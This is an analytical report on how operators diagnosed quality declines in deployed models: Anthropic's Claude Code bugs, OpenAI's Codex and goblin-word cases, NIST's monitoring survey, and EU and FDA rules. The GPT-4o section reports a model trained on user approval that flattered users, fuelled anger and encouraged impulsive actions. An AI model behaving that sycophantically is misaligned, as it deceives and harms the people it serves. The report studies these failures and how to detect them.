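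Users noticed because the bad answers were concentrated on some of them, but staff could not tell the cause from their complaints. The early reports looked like normal variation, and Anthropic opened its investigation only in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. The symptoms differed between platforms, and the company's privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic declared the matter resolved on 17 September, 43 days after the first fault began, according to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

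The evidence for the third fault varies by model. Engineers confirmed that it affected Haiku 3.5. They reversed the change for Opus 3 because users' reports were consistent with the same bug. They could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that distinguish working from broken versions more reliably, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

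The 2026 changes were in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states that the API was unaffected. A test of whether the API still served the same model would therefore have correctly found no change while Claude Code's users were getting worse results.

Evaluation results failed to match users' judgments for a different reason each time. Before lowering the default reasoning effort, Anthropic found in its own tests that the lower setting gave slightly worse answers much faster, but it misjudged how much users would mind the loss in quality. With the word limits, several weeks of testing showed no decline. Engineers later removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the limits caused a 3 per cent drop.

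The bug that deleted the model's reasoning was in a feedback loop, because Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation for the model to use on later turns. Engineers meant the software to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Instead, it cleared reasoning on every later turn of that session, and the model became forgetful and repetitive. A test that starts a fresh conversation for each question could not trigger the bug. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and one of them suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The bug also made the software resend text that it would otherwise have stored. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected, so complaints about quality and about limits probably had the same cause.

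Anthropic's responses to user complaints also formed a feedback loop. The company had lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort because users complained that it sometimes thought for so long that it seemed to freeze. Users then complained that it was less intelligent, and the company reversed the change after 34 days. The model had not changed, but the mechanism for correcting it had overcorrected. If that mechanism counts as part of the deployed AI's controller, then the controller had degraded.

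Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the exact public version and to test every change to the system prompt on each model. It will also wait before releasing any change that might reduce quality, then release it gradually. In a retrospective test of its code-review tool with all the relevant code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug that deleted reasoning, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

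Slow diagnosis can also make user complaints, which operators depend on, a less reliable signal. Fortune (2026) reports that some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier replies. Users who leave send no more reports, and those who stay may start to blame every bad answer on a hidden fault. Either reaction changes the number of complaints even if the system stays the same.

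### Separating faults from changing use

OpenAI faced similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, after launching a new model on 15 September 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the Codex team found several small faults and changes in how people used the product, but no single large fault. Only this one of the five investigations attributes part of the problem to changing use.

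The team had seen nothing wrong in its own use of Codex or in the main product metrics. It first reduced the number of things that could differ between users. Everyone at OpenAI moved to the same setup as outside customers, and engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn on parts of the software for only some users. A new feedback command let the engineers trace a reported conversation to the machine that had produced it. A small group then spent a working week proposing causes and testing them one at a time.

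The team ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware and found slightly worse performance on some older machines. It also trained models to predict how many users stayed from hour to hour, using the software version, time of day, hardware and other details of their requests. The retention data gave the evaluation results some support. Retention alone would be weak evidence, because users served by older machines may differ in other ways. The evaluations avoid this problem because the tasks are the same on every machine.

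In other evaluations, the team compared versions of the command-line program, two months of prompt changes, and runs with and without web search, and found that none of them explained a decline. The team also found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, but it affected less than 0.25 per cent of sessions.

The change in use was that a growing share of sessions used compaction. In compaction, Codex has the model summarise a conversation that has nearly filled its context window, then clears the window and continues from the summary. Evaluations confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. A larger share of sessions with compaction can therefore lower the average success rate even if Codex does as well as before on each kind of session. Suppose that Codex succeeds in 80 per cent of sessions without compaction and 60 per cent of those with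 it. If the share with compaction rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the overall success rate falls from 78 to 74 per cent.

The decline within a session is a feedback effect, because the model is working from a summary it wrote itself. It is less clear why more sessions used compaction. If people brought larger projects to Codex for their own reasons, that was an environment change. Tibo writes that new features, including compaction, encouraged some of the shifts in behaviour, which would make the product partly responsible. The number of turns and tokens per session had stayed fairly steady in the preceding weeks, which is somewhat at odds with users simply having longer conversations. However, people were connecting more outside tools.

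The team improved the summaries and added a warning about long conversations, which should change users' behaviour again. It published no scores, so outsiders can't tell what share of the complaints came from the hardware, the bugs or the changing use. Still, its method came closer to separating the causes than those of the other companies. The team isolated faults in the system by repeating tests on fixed tasks, then found from usage records which kinds of session had become more common.

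### User approval as a training signal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

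OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This created a feedback loop in which users rated the model's answers and their ratings changed the model's weights.

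OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

Even if the A/B test was perfectly randomised, it could have misled the company, because it measured thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had been trained partly on those same ratings. A larger test would not have corrected this error in what was measured. Suppose that 60 per cent of users approve of a candid answer and 66 per cent approve of a flattering one. With 1,000 ratings for each version, the difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the flattering version would usually win. With 100,000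 ratings each, the standard error is about 0.2 points, and the company would almost certainly choose the flattering version.

A comparison with an archived launch model would have the same problem. If the service scored both versions by user approval, it would record the more sycophantic one as an improvement. To find this kind of degradation, an operator needs a measure that was not used in training. The testers' impressions came closest to such a measure, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the signals from users were positive, and it later called that decision wrong.

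User feedback, which had helped to cause the problem, then helped to reveal it. OpenAI cites early usage, internal signals and user feedback as the evidence it considered over the weekend. A rating of one answer records whether it pleased the user at that moment, while a complaint after several days of use can reflect a pattern. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That should reduce the error, although long-term satisfaction would also become part of the loop once OpenAI trained on it.

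Restoring the old version is good evidence that the update caused the behaviour, but it does not show which part of the update did. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published a comparison between versions trained with and without the user ratings. It also says ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations can sometimes make sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The company has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

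### A habit that spread through several models

OpenAI has also traced a much smaller fault across successive models, which had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The habit was mostly harmless, and it was unusually easy to follow because rare words are easy to count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase.

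The rise could have been an environment change if more people had started talking about goblins online. To check this, OpenAI looked at where the mentions occurred. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. These figures imply that the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average response from the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a general trend would have spread more evenly.

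This comparison is not conclusive, because people who choose a nerdy personality may also like fantasy games and bring up goblins themselves. Evidence from training is stronger because it does not depend on who the users are. OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to favour answers with those words. During training, mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions, so the increase had spread beyond the intended personality.

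OpenAI then found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data for supervised fine-tuning, a stage in which a model learns to imitate chosen answers. Earlier models had written some of the answers in that data. The likely loop is that the reward made the words more common, the resulting answers entered the training data, and the next model learned the habit from them. Pagan and colleagues call this an ML model loop. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model trained without the recycled answers, so the loop's share of the increase is unknown.

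The production records fit this explanation. GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures less often after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so the company removed the faulty reward and filtered the data too late to help that model. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex to avoid such words. The delay in this loop was a model generation, far longer than the days it took to restore GPT-4o.

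OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had training records and a large group of responses without the Nerdy instructions to compare with the rest. Hospitals usually cannot break their records down this way. At Duke, the readmission score's predictive value would fall from its highest published figure to its lowest if follow-up care prevented one in eight readmissions among flagged patients. A less accurate model could produce the same drop.

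### What practitioners told NIST

These five cases come from two companies. NIST gathered views from a much wider group for its survey of monitoring. Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. These add up to 216, although the report gives the total as over 250. About 200 of the participants came from outside government. They also reviewed 87 papers, with a cut-off in June 2025, before four of the five accounts above appeared.

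They sorted the comments and papers into six categories of monitoring:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether the service runs consistently
- human factors, or how people interact with the system
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and rules
- large-scale effects on society

Detecting drift falls under functionality. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become stale. One asked how a tighter loop between monitoring and intervention affects drift monitoring, which is very close to the problem that control engineers studied. The report does not answer the question. It also notes that the correct answers needed to check a deployed system often arrive late, cost too much or do not exist.

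Feedback between people and AI falls under human factors, where "feedback" has a broader meaning than in control engineering. Some workshop comments concerned how to use customers' views to improve a model, or how to involve the public. Others were closer to loop-induced change. For example, one participant asked how to document how people change their behaviour after using a system. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the subject.

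The classification has a practical drawback. A company that organised its monitoring by these categories would have one team looking for drift and another studying how users respond. The Codex investigation needed both, because the engineers had to know that performance fell after each compaction and that more sessions were using compaction.

Several other findings match the companies' experience. Participants described logs fragmented across distributed systems and conflicts between monitoring and privacy. Anthropic had trouble with privacy limits in 2025. Participants also warned that automated requests for feedback draw responses mainly from unhappy users, so an operator that counts complaints is sampling mostly those users.

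The survey shows which problems practitioners consider important, but it doesn't measure how often they fail to diagnose a decline. The workshops were small and invitation-only, nobody recorded the sessions, and two reviewers sorted the comments using notes. NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes the report's main contribution as identifying and organising the challenges. The report does not test any method for overcoming them.

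### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, that continue to learn after release. Providers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loop.

The provision covers only some of the feedback loops that complicate monitoring. It would apply to a lender that keeps retraining a model on the loans it approved, but not to a readmission model that is never updated, even if follow-up care altered most of the outcomes in its records. The provision is also about biased outputs, but accurate warnings can distort a model's performance figures too when people act on them.

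Article 72 is broader. It requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and to use that data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. Each provider needs a monitoring plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Chapter IX*).

This summer, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

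| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general date of application, which covers Article 72 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where product laws can replace some requirements |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring |
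| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 applies to high-risk AI in regulated products |

Article 72 therefore already applies, but only to providers of high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems are among those postponed, so the article probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

The Commission can also limit Article 15 for regulated products where another EU law gives at least equal protection. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. The amending regulation's explanation of this exemption does not make clear whether routine retraining counts as a significant change, an important question for models retrained on data that their own outputs have influenced.

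Neither article prescribes a method for telling a feedback effect from a fault or an outside change. The original Act would have had the Commission impose a standard template for monitoring plans, but the European Union dropped this to let providers design monitoring that suits their own organisation. Harmonised standards could add some detail, since the Act presumes that a system which follows them meets the corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, and the others were still in development. A provider could choose a holdout, a silent copy of the launch model or an ordinary control chart, although the chart alone cannot separate the causes.

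The amended Act also mentions feedback loops in a rule on sensitive data. Under strict safeguards, companies may process information such as ethnicity or health to find and correct harmful bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". For systems that are not high-risk, the rule allows this processing but does not require companies to look for such bias.

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates AI tools that count as medical devices. In September 2025, it asked for public comment on how to measure these devices' performance in everyday use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request imposed no new duties. Manufacturers must already report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, but a gradual loss of accuracy may produce no single event to report.

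The agency also lets manufacturers seek advance authorisation for a predetermined change control plan, which describes how they intend to update a model and test each update. Such a plan governs the manufacturer's own changes and is not enough by itself to determine why measured accuracy has fallen.
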